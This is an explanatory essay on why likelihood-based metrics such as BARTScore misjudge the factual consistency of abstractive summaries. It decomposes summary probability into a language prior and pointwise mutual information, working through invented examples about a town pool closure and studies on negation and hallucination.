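# Why generation likelihood misjudges the factual consistency of abstractive summaries

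## Factual consistency and scoring a summary by its generation probability

Extractive systems summarise a document by copying sentences from it. Abstractive systems write new sentences, so they can paraphrase and condense, but they can also state things that the document does not support. In *Get To The Point* (2017), See, Liu and Manning named inaccurate factual detail and repetition as the two main faults of the neural abstractive systems of the time. Checking for factual errors by hand means reading every document in full, so researchers have looked for automatic scores. One of these, from Yuan, Neubig and Liu's *BARTScore* (2021), rates a summary by the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to it, given the document.

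Take an invented news item:

> Eastbrook council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in March. Councillors said the town could not afford the £2 million of repairs the building needs. A residents' group had handed in a petition with 4,000 signatures asking for the pool to stay open.

And two summaries of it:

- **A.** Eastbrook will lose its swimming pool in March because the council cannot pay for repairs.
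- **B.** Eastbrook council has voted to keep the town's swimming pool open after a petition with 4,000 signatures.

Both read like news copy. A follows from the item and B reverses the outcome of the vote, but a reader who had only the summaries could not tell which was wrong. A score for factual consistency has to put A above B. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, pointed out that the metrics then in use did not measure whether a summary agreed with its document. ROUGE, the most common of them, counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. BARTScore does use the document, but the probability it assigns to a sentence also depends on how ordinary the sentence is, so a fluent and familiar error like B may score well, and an accurate summary with unusual wording or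 content may score badly.

### Consistency, factuality, fluency and relevance

A summary is factually consistent with its document, or faithful to it, if everything it states follows from the document. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) gave nearly this definition to the annotators who rated summaries for *SummEval*: a consistent summary contains "only statements that are entailed by the source document". Paraphrase and safe inference are acceptable, as when Summary A says "cannot pay" where the item says "could not afford".

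Factuality is truth in the world, whereas factual consistency is agreement with the source. Suppose a summary says the Eastbrook pool opened in 1974, which is true, but the source gives no date. The summary is factual on that point but inconsistent. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, count such additions as inconsistent even when they are accurate. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, instead accept true background knowledge if it improves the summary. Yuan and colleagues use the word "factuality" for factual consistency.

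A summary is fluent if its wording is grammatical and natural, and relevant if it selects the important content. A summary of the Eastbrook item that mentioned only the number of signatures would be consistent and fluent but not very relevant. Two machine summaries in *SummEval*, both about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, show that fluency and consistency can differ widely. One has tidy sentences but includes the error "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". Expert raters, scoring from 1 to 5, gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. The other repeats a word ("caught on camera camera camera") but is factually correct, and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Crowd workers hardly distinguished the two qualities in the same pair, giving the first summary 3.4 for both.

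### Distorted content and added content

Maynez and colleagues call unsupported content hallucination and classify it by where it comes from. An intrinsic error misuses material from the document. Summary B is an example, because the council, the vote and the petition are all in the item, but B puts them together wrongly. An extrinsic error adds material that the document does not contain, such as the pool's opening date.

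Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely Labour rival. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not say that he had been mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because no Nigel appears in the article. A third added that the election was in 2016, which was correct and was in the journalist's summary, but was not in the article. Extrinsic content can therefore be true, though it seldom was. More than 90% of the hallucinations from the best of the four systems they rated were wrong.

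To find out how common unsupported content is, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark up summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, one from each of four systems and one by the journalist. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries, and intrinsic errors in 17% to 20%. Because of how the dataset was created, the journalists' summaries did no better overall, at 77%, although only 7% of them had intrinsic errors.

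### Two news datasets

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built the XSum dataset for *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author. XSum removes that sentence and uses it as the summary of the remaining text. Details that the journalist stated only in the introduction are then missing from the document, so a system trained on these pairs sees many examples in which the reference summary contains something the document does not.

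The other standard collection, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that people wrote for them. The version that See and colleagues used has about 312,000 pairs, with articles of 781 tokens and summaries of 56 tokens on average. It remains a standard setting in work as recent as *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026). Narayan and colleagues compared the two collections, treating CNN and the Daily Mail separately:

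| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average document length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Summary words not in the document | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Two-word sequences not in the document | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| Four-word sequences not in the document | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| ROUGE-1 from copying the opening sentences | 29.2 | 40.7 | 16.3 |

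The table shows that more than half of the two-word sequences in CNN/Daily Mail's reference summaries are new, so the common description of the dataset as nearly extractive is a little loose. But copying still works very well on it. See and colleagues found that the first three sentences of the article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, ahead of their best abstractive model at 39.5, and Fabbri and colleagues found that most neural systems trained on the dataset do little rewording. On XSum, copying the opening sentence works very poorly. Good results on CNN/Daily Mail summaries therefore mostly show that a scoring method can handle text close to the source.

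### Comparing a score with human judgement

Researchers usually test an automatic score by its correlation with human ratings. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means perfect disagreement. Pearson's coefficient uses the values, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. Researchers can calculate any of these over individual summaries or over system averages, and a score that ranks systems well may still often put individual summaries in the wrong order. Correlation also does not show why the score and the ratings agree. If fluent summaries tend to be consistent, a score that tracks fluency will correlate with consistency ratings, which makes fluency a confounder.

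For catching errors one needs a yes-or-no decision. The simplest rule sets a threshold and flags every summary that scores below it. Let a "positive" be a summary that the rule flags as inconsistent. A true positive (TP) is then an inconsistent summary that the rule flags, and a true negative (TN) a consistent one that it passes. A false negative (FN) is a missed error, and a false positive (FP) is a false alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inconsistent summaries flagged and the share of consistent summaries passed:

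$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Laban and colleagues adopted this measure for a benchmark of six datasets. They label consistent summaries as positive, the reverse of the convention above, but this only swaps the two fractions and does not change the result.

Plain accuracy would be misleading because the datasets are so imbalanced. By the criterion Laban and colleagues used, 91% of the *SummEval* summaries are consistent, so a checker that never flags anything has 91% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as guessing. Or suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries are inconsistent, and a checker flags 60 of those along with 180 of the 900 consistent ones. Its plain accuracy is 78%, lower than the 90% it would get by flagging nothing, but its balanced accuracy is 70%.

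Raising the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. Laban and colleagues picked a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled validation examples, which seems to favour scores whose typical values shift from one kind of text to another. Someone with new documents and no labels has to guess the threshold. As a secondary measure, they reported the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

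### How the model assigns a probability to a given summary

*BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model behind BARTScore. The model handles text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones ("Eastbrook" might become "East" and "brook"). Its encoder takes in the whole document at once and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the context on both sides. Its decoder works through the output from left to right. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the output so far and the encoder's numbers.

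Lewis and colleagues trained the large version of BART on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. They masked 30% of each passage's tokens and shuffled its sentences, then adjusted the model to make the original passage as probable as possible. Importantly for scoring, they also noted that BART becomes an ordinary language model if the whole passage is removed, because the decoder can then rely only on what text is usually like.

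When BART writes a summary, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next step. To score an existing summary, the scorer instead feeds the decoder that summary's tokens one by one, regardless of which tokens the decoder would have chosen, and records the probability of each. This method, called teacher forcing, is also a standard way to train such models. See and colleagues, for example, gave their decoder the previous word of the reference summary at every training step. Because the tokens are supplied, the scoring model need not be the model that wrote the summary. A wrong word also becomes part of the input for every later prediction. Once "keep the town's swimming pool" has been entered, "open" is a likely next word.

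### The BARTScore formula

For a document $x$, a summary $y$ of $m$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$, Yuan and colleagues define

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $\omega_t$ is a weight. They weight all tokens equally. With $\omega_t = 1/m$ the score is the mean log-probability per token, so a long summary does not lose merely for being long. They also tried ignoring very common words, giving rare words more weight, and weighting each token by its prior probability, and none of these beat equal weights. "The" therefore counts for as much as "close".

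In a made-up example, the four tokens "voted to keep the" have probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.11, −2.30 and −0.22, with a mean of −0.83. If "close" replaces "keep" with a probability of 0.6 and the other three probabilities stay the same, the mean rises to −0.38. Here the score works as intended, because the document makes "close" more likely and the correct version scores higher.

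Log-probability scores are never positive and mean little on their own. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025) calls them difficult to explain and rescales them by the score a reference text gets when compared with itself.

Yuan and colleagues label the direction from document to summary "faithfulness", and it is the one that matters for consistency. The formula can also run from reference to summary, from summary to reference, or both ways with an average, to measure how much the two texts overlap. Recent papers often use these other directions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), for instance, reports the probability of the reference given the summary, so a BARTScore in a results table does not always involve the source document.

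Changing $\theta$ gives further variants. Yuan and colleagues tested the original BART, a version fine-tuned (trained further) on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and a third version that was then also trained on paraphrases. They also tried adding short prompts such as "in summary". The CNN/Daily Mail version is the usual choice for consistency because it did best on three of their four consistency test sets. Its fine-tuning also ties its probabilities to the house style of news highlights.

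### The reasoning behind the score

Yuan and colleagues give the basic idea in a sentence: a high-quality text "will be easily generated based on source or reference text". A survey by Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, finds the same assumption behind later probability-based metrics such as GPTScore, which applies it to larger language models. Applied to consistency, the argument runs:

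1. A good summary is easy to generate from its document.
2. The probability that a pretrained model assigns to the summary, given the document, measures that ease.
3. Therefore a high probability indicates that the summary is consistent with the document.

Step 3 is the claim to test, and it does not follow from the other two as they stand. Premise 1 is that good summaries are easy to generate, but step 3 requires something closer to the converse, that summaries which are easy to generate are good. Maynez and colleagues raised this objection the year before BARTScore appeared, noting that models can produce text that is inconsistent with the input and still has a reasonable log-likelihood. Using a threshold also relies on premise 1, because it means treating a low score as a sign of error. If some consistent summaries are hard to generate, the threshold will flag them.

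The argument also shifts between two senses of "good". Premise 1 is plausible for quality in general, which includes fluency and relevance, but step 3 is about consistency alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest using the same document-to-summary score to judge fluency and coherence too. But the more fluent of the two palace-guard summaries is the less consistent one, so a single score cannot rank them correctly on both qualities.

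## What the probability of a summary is made of

The probability of a summary given its document is the probability the summary would have without any document, multiplied by the factor by which the document raises or lowers it. The first quantity, the language prior, is the same for every document. It therefore cannot reflect whether this document supports the summary, but BARTScore counts it in full.

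### The two terms

For a document $x$ and a summary $y$, multiply and divide $p(y \mid x)$ by $p(y)$ and take logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The last term is the pointwise mutual information, $\text{PMI}(x;y)$. It is positive if the document makes the summary more probable, negative if it makes the summary less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. By Bayes' rule it also equals $\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$, so it also measures how much the summary changes the probability of the document. *MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) derives the same split for image captions and calls the two terms "linguistic" and "association". *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) brought PMI to summarization, using it to choose words during generation.

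Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the split also holds for the mean per token:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The left-hand side is BARTScore with equal weights. The right-hand side is the sum of the mean prior and the mean PMI, which is the gain from having the document. Raising the mean prior by 0.5 therefore raises the score as much as raising the mean PMI by 0.5.

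The second term is the true PMI only if $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y \mid x)$ over all possible documents, weighted by how common each document is. For single tokens, the weights become $p(x \mid y_{<t})$, because the words so far narrow down what the document might be. (Van der Poel and colleagues omit these weights, presumably as shorthand.) Nobody can sum over all documents, so in practice people estimate $p(y)$ with a separate language model or a blank input. The two terms still add up to the likelihood, but the second then only approximates PMI.

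At some positions the document may do little to help the model predict the next token. The token's probability is then nearly the same with or without the document, so its score comes almost entirely from the prior. Van der Poel and colleagues suspected that hallucinations begin at these positions, when an uncertain model falls back on text that was frequent in training. They tested part of this idea on the 500 XSum reference summaries from Maynez and colleagues' annotation study. BART's predictions were more spread out at the first token of an unsupported passage (average entropy 3.1) than at supported tokens (2.4). This fits the suspicion, although entropy alone can't show whether the probability had gone to frequent words.

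### A wrong summary with the higher score

Take two more summaries of the item about Eastbrook council's vote to close the pool:

- **C.** Eastbrook baths will shut in March over a £2 million repair bill.
- **D.** The council has agreed to keep the swimming pool open.

C is accurate, but it contains a place name, a sum of money and the slightly old-fashioned "baths", none of which a model could easily predict without the item. D is wrong, in words that would fit hundreds of local news stories. Suppose a model gives them the following mean log-probabilities per token (the numbers are invented):

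| | With the document | Without the document | Gain (PMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (accurate) | −1.8 | −5.0 | 3.2 |
| D (wrong) | −1.5 | −2.6 | 1.1 |

Likelihood ranks D first, by 0.3, and PMI ranks C first, by 2.1. The document multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 25 in C and by only 3 in D. But D scores 2.4 higher than C on the prior, which outweighs its 2.1 deficit on the gain.

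PMI gives the right answer here, but partly for the wrong reason. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a summary's gain cannot exceed the distance from its prior to zero. That limit is 2.6 for D, so D could not have reached C's 3.2 even if the document had made every token of D certain. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* that PMI tends to inflate the scores of rare texts. PMI can therefore err in the opposite direction from likelihood, which favours ordinary summaries.

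### Wording and content inside the prior

It is tempting to think of the prior as a measure of fluency, but it also depends on how often people say such things. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two. In their account a writer first has a message, which may be common or rare, and then expresses it with or without a grammatical error. Their full formula sums over every message that could lie behind a sentence, but usually one message dominates, and then roughly

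$$\log p(\text{sentence}) \approx \log p(\text{message}) + \log p(\text{form} \mid \text{message})$$

The two parts can favor different sentences. People write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia, so a model with accurate probabilities might give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself". If writers made that slip once in 1,000 sentences, and the message were 5,000 times as common, the ungrammatical sentence would be five times as probable. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, likewise gave the incorrect "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", which makes sense because Earth has only one moon.

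*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) held the grammar fixed and varied only the content in about 2,000 pairs of sentences, including "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." Log-probability was a good guide to which event was plausible. That is useful for studying what models have learned about the world, but it is a problem for a consistency score, since a summary can score low for accurately reporting an implausible event.

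For summaries, plausibility seems to be more troublesome than fluency. A human rater can spot clumsy wording without reading the document, but D reads well, and so does an accurate report of something odd. News is largely about unusual events. If the Eastbrook pool had closed because otters had moved in, "because otters had moved in" would be grammatical but have a very low prior, while "because of rising costs" would have a much higher one. Plausibility may still be some evidence of factuality, since common claims are often true, but it is very weak evidence of what a particular article reported.

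Even the part of the prior that concerns wording follows human judgement only loosely. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built nonsense passages by joining frequent four-token sequences from Wikipedia in random order. They scored the passages by perplexity under a larger version of GPT-2, where lower perplexity means more probable text. Real paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6, while nonsense made from the ten most frequent sequences had 4.5. The last tokens of each sequence were easy to predict, and there were enough of them to offset the unpredictable jumps between sequences. He and colleagues did not find this failure in the translation and summarization metrics they tested, probably because random sequences fit the source or reference so badly that a very low PMI outweighed the high prior.

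### Equal priors and fair tests

For two summaries of the same document, subtract one decomposition from the other:

$$\log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} + \big[\text{PMI}(x;y_1) - \text{PMI}(x;y_2)\big]$$

If the two priors are equal, the first term on the right is zero, so likelihood and PMI rank the summaries in the same order and by the same margin. (For per-token scores, the mean priors must be equal.) If the priors differ, the two rankings disagree only when the summary with the lower PMI has the higher prior and the gap in priors is larger than the gap in PMI, as with C and D.

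A test that pairs each accurate summary with a wrong one of equal prior probability shows whether the model uses the document, since the prior can't help. But likelihood and PMI get identical results on this test, so it can't show what happens when the wrong summary has the higher prior. A test whose wrong summaries have lower priors than the accurate ones favours likelihood.

Lin and colleagues found both situations in benchmarks for matching captions to images, where the image takes the place of the document. Some benchmarks make wrong captions by scrambling the true one, so a model has to choose between "a white duck spreads its wings while in the water" and "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". A language model could often choose correctly without the image. Other benchmarks use wrong captions that read naturally, such as "people are cooking in a kitchen" for a picture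 of people only posing there. In that example, the prior slightly favours the wrong caption.

They also worked out when the prior ought to count. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ be the model's probabilities, and let $p_{\text{test}}(y)$ be how often the text $y$ is the right answer in the test. If $p(x \mid y)$ is the same in training and in the test, which they admit is a strong assumption, Bayes' rule gives the best score as

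$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{p_{\text{test}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

If right answers in the test are distributed like text in training, the fraction equals 1 and plain likelihood is best. If every candidate is equally likely to be right, $p_{\text{test}}(y)$ is constant and ranking by PMI is best. Using likelihood to judge consistency therefore assumes that ordinary summaries are more often consistent, roughly in proportion to their prior probability. That may hold for a poor summarizer, whose errors are often garbled, but there is no obvious reason it would hold for a good one.

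Chung and colleagues compared the two scores on a counting task where the prior sometimes favoured the wrong caption. Image-captioning models give small numbers higher probability because most training pictures contain few objects. When the wrong captions had a balanced mix of numbers, likelihood picked the right caption 65.4% of the time and PMI 70.0%. When all the numbers were small, likelihood was right 71.1% of the time and PMI 73.2%. The gap was much wider when the true captions had large numbers and the wrong ones had small numbers, with likelihood at 66.8% and PMI at 76.7%. Another test used grey pictures of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables, with captions like "This tomato is gray" and "This tomato is red". On average, likelihood scored the usual colour higher for a third of the kinds, and PMI did so for only one.

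Flagging summaries with a fixed threshold is even further from the equal-prior case, because it compares summaries of different documents, and those summaries may have very different priors. Hu and colleagues measured a similar effect for grammar. When they compared sentences in matched pairs, the grammatical one had the higher probability about 80% of the time. When they pooled all the sentences, the area under the ROC curve never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The drop is not enormous, but the pooled figure is the relevant one for a threshold, which is also applied to unmatched texts.

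A fair test of likelihood would therefore include wrong summaries that are more ordinary than the right ones and wrong summaries that are less ordinary, balanced so that the prior alone scores close to chance. At the least, it should report how well the prior does without the document. This is needed because *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that perplexity, length and word overlap could each match human ratings about as well as metrics designed for the purpose.

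### One false word among twenty

Averaging over tokens causes a separate problem. Take a summary of 20 tokens in which a false word with probability 0.03 replaces a true one with probability 0.6. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, the mean falls by

$$\frac{\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.03}{20} = \frac{3.00}{20} = 0.15$$

Suppose instead that the facts stay the same but three words are replaced with rare synonyms, each with a probability of 0.1 where the usual word would have 0.5. Each synonym lowers the total log-probability by 1.61, so the mean falls by $3 \times 1.61 / 20 = 0.24$. This summary scores lower than the one with the false word, even if that word is "keep" in place of "close". A false word affects the mean even less in a longer summary. At 56 tokens, the average for CNN/Daily Mail, the same false word lowers it by only 0.05.

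Subtracting the prior removes the penalty for using a less common synonym, but it doesn't change the effect of the false word. If the usual word has a probability of 0.05 without the document and the synonym 0.01, and the document multiplies both by ten, the two words have the same PMI. But if the true and false words are equally probable without the document, replacing the true word with the false one lowers the mean PMI by 0.15, the same amount as it lowered the mean log-probability.

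*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) gives the token scores BARTScore assigns to a translation when comparing it with a human reference. In the reference, Mike goes to the bookstore with "my friend" on Thursday. The translation has Jerry going "happily" with "friend" on Friday, and its mean score is −3.81. Two errors stand out in the token scores: "Jerry" has a log-probability of −15.90, and "happily" has −13.21 once Mike has replaced Jerry. Correcting both raises the mean to −1.89. The wrong day is much harder to spot, because "Friday" then scores −4.51, hardly below the correct name "Mike" at −4.44. A reader would surely mind the wrong day more than the missing "my", but changing "Friday" to "Thursday" adds only 2.1 in log-probability, while restoring "my" adds 3.7 because it makes "friend" much easier to predict.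 With both corrections, the mean is −1.24.

Yuan and colleagues tried weighting tokens by how common or predictable each word is, without success. A decisive error can be a very common word, so such weights may not single it out. Extra weight for rare words would also increase the penalty on harmless synonyms.

Researchers who use token probabilities to judge whether a language model's answer is correct have run into the same difficulty. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that one unusual word can lower the average for a whole response. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) proposes weighting each token by how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is deleted, as measured by a second model. This is closer to what a consistency score needs, but the score then depends partly on the second model. It is also unclear whether selecting tokens helps for the expected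 reason. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that one method multiplies the probabilities of selected tokens, so its result depends on how many it selects as well as on how probable they are.

### Association is not entailment

Suppose someone had the exact prior and had also solved the problem of averaging. PMI would still only measure how strongly the document and the wording of the summary go together. Compare two sentences about the Eastbrook item:

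- Eastbrook council voted to close the swimming pool.
- Eastbrook council voted not to close the swimming pool.

Suppose each word is one token, and the document adds 16 in total to the log-probability of the eight words the two sentences share and subtracts 1.5 from that of "not". The first sentence then has a PMI of 16, or 2.0 per token, and the second has 14.5, or 1.6 per token. Conditioning on the document therefore makes a sentence that contradicts it about two million times more probable. This estimate is sound, because someone who has just read about Eastbrook's pool is far more likely to write a false sentence about it than someone who has never heard of it. A true but general summary, such as "A town is losing a public amenity to save money", shares few words with the document and might gain only 0.9 per token, so PMI would rank it below the contradiction. Summary B also benefits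 from shared words, since it repeats the petition and its 4,000 signatures while getting the vote wrong.

What the score ought to measure is whether the document makes the summary true. Glickman, Dagan and Koppel (2005), in *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment*, drew this distinction long before BARTScore. By their definition, a text $t$ probabilistically entails a hypothesis $h$ if

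$$P(h \text{ is true} \mid t) > P(h \text{ is true})$$

This is also a statement about pointwise mutual information, but one of the two events is the truth of $h$, whereas in the summary score it is the appearance of a particular string of words. Truth is much harder to estimate. Glickman and colleagues built a working model from 810,000 Reuters stories. They began by treating a word as "true" of a story if it appeared there, and a hypothesis as true if all its content words were. The model agreed with human judges on about 70% of cases. One of its mistakes was inferring that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates when the story was about the Federal Reserve keeping them unchanged.

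Their definition is also weaker than factual consistency. In their example, a woman's birth in France makes it more likely that she speaks French. This counts as probabilistic entailment, but it does not establish that she speaks the language. A summary of her life that added "she speaks French" would still state something the document does not.

How much negation misleads actual scores is less clear than the argument might suggest. He et al. inserted negations into CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries, and negation is not among the many blind spots they list for BARTScore. But their test compares each summary with its own negated version, which shares its topic words, so most of the association cancels. The same happens with the two Eastbrook sentences above, where PMI also gives the right order. A harder test would compare a negated sentence with a true one in quite different words.

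*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in larger models. Six open-weight models were given pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a", each with one right and one wrong continuation. On the negated prompts, the models gave the right answer the higher probability only 45% to 58% of the time. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the ratio between the two answers in the right direction. The same two answers appear after both prompts, so their priors cancel in that comparison. The models had processed the negation, but the shift was often too small to outweigh the more familiar answer. Disabling attention in the later layers raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, which suggests that learned associations had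 been overriding the negation.

Newer systems have the same weakness when they write answers. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models could answer and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". The eight models repeated the original answer, here Madrid, in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The six open-weight models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. These experiments put the negation in a question, so they are only indirect evidence about scoring summaries.

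## Unsupported summaries that receive high scores

When the document does little to determine the next token, a summariser tends to generate one that commonly follows the preceding words. A model that scores the finished summary tends to assign that token a high probability for the same reason.

Suppose a summariser has written "Eastbrook swimming pool is to close" and has to go on. The item about the council's vote supports several continuations (the repair bill, the petition, the date), so no single next word stands out. One candidate is "with", because news reports of closures often continue "with the loss of 20 jobs". The item does not mention jobs. The probabilities might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

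| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| with | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| the | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| loss | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| of | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| jobs | 0.97 | −0.03 |

Only "with" and "20" are improbable given the words before them, and the mean log-probability is −1.02. Suppose the seven tokens of the accurate ending "because repairs would cost £2 million" have probabilities of 0.15, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Their mean log-probability is −1.03, so the score barely distinguishes the invented job losses from the real repair bill.

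A "high" score here is only relatively high. Where the next token is uncertain, no token can have a probability near 1, but an unsupported word can still enter the summary if it is more probable than the alternatives. The phrase it begins will score well if it is as predictable as ordinary accurate text.

### Uncertainty where hallucinations begin

For their test on the 500 annotated XSum references, van der Poel and colleagues turned the annotators' markings into a label for each token and separated the first token of each unsupported passage from the later ones. Then they fed the references to two summarisers, a BART model fine-tuned on XSum and a transformer trained on XSum alone. At each position they recorded the probability of the reference's token and the entropy of the whole prediction:

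$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid y_{<t}, x) \log p(y \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Entropy is near zero if one token has almost all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

| Reference tokens | Entropy, BART | Entropy, transformer | Log-probability, BART | Log-probability, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2.39 | 3.69 | −2.15 | −3.58 |
| Unsupported, first in passage | 3.11 | 4.20 | −3.48 | −5.62 |
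| Unsupported, later in passage | 2.45 | 3.74 | −2.35 | −5.01 |

(Their text and their appendix attach the entropy figures to opposite models. The table follows the text, which fits BART's higher probabilities.)

Entropy rises at the first unsupported token and then falls almost to the level of supported text, as one would expect if the model guesses once and then continues from its guess. But unsupported passages often begin with a name or a date, which is hard to predict even when the document contains it. The first tokens of supported names and dates would therefore be a fairer baseline than supported text in general.

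Van der Poel and colleagues then changed how the summariser chooses its words. Normally it uses beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial summaries at each step. Their method, conditional PMI decoding (CPMI), scores each candidate token by

$$\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}\{H \ge \tau\} \cdot \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{H \ge \tau\}$ equals 1 if the entropy is at least the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the summariser uses ordinary probability when its uncertainty is low and subtracts part of the prior when its uncertainty is high. The prior comes from a separate language model trained on XSum articles and summaries. Subtracting it at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference, by 3.1%, while subtracting it only at high-entropy steps lowered ROUGE-L by 1.0%.

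The evidence that CPMI reduces hallucination is weak. For BART, ROUGE-L did not change, and the score from a detector of unsupported words trained for XSum rose only from 0.126 to 0.128. The score from FactCC, an entailment classifier trained on CNN/Daily Mail, fell from 0.232 to 0.227. For the weaker transformer, the XSum detector's score rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and FactCC's fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues put more trust in the XSum detector, which is reasonable, but no human rated the new summaries. In one of their examples, a driver had killed a motorcyclist, but the transformer with CPMI produced a summary in which he crashed into a car and killed "a couple".

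They also rescored the 500 references. For BART, CPMI lowered the average log-probability of first unsupported tokens by 0.13, but it also lowered the averages for supported tokens and later unsupported tokens by 0.07 each. (The formula alone could only raise a score, because it subtracts a negative log-probability, so they presumably converted the results back into probabilities.) Even the 0.13 probably overstates CPMI's effect, because they had chosen $\lambda$ and $\tau$ on the same 500 summaries, partly to make those first tokens improbable.

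Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* that the words a model falls back on depend on the topic. In their example, a Scottish business group expects many firms to have a successful 2017, but the CPMI summary has the group issuing "a warning". That word is common in stories about the economy, though not especially common in English overall. Their method subtracts from a token's score its log-probability given three keywords from the article (here "Economy, Businesses, GDP"). The idea is sensible, but the gain is small. On AlignScore, an automatic consistency checker, BART's summaries scored 60.02 with beam search, 60.09 with CPMI and 60.78 with the keywords.

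### References that add facts

A model can also assign high probability to an unsupported statement because it learned to generate such statements. Training raises the probability of each reference summary, whether or not the document supports it. If references often give a politician's party when the article does not, the model can reduce its training loss by predicting the party anyway.

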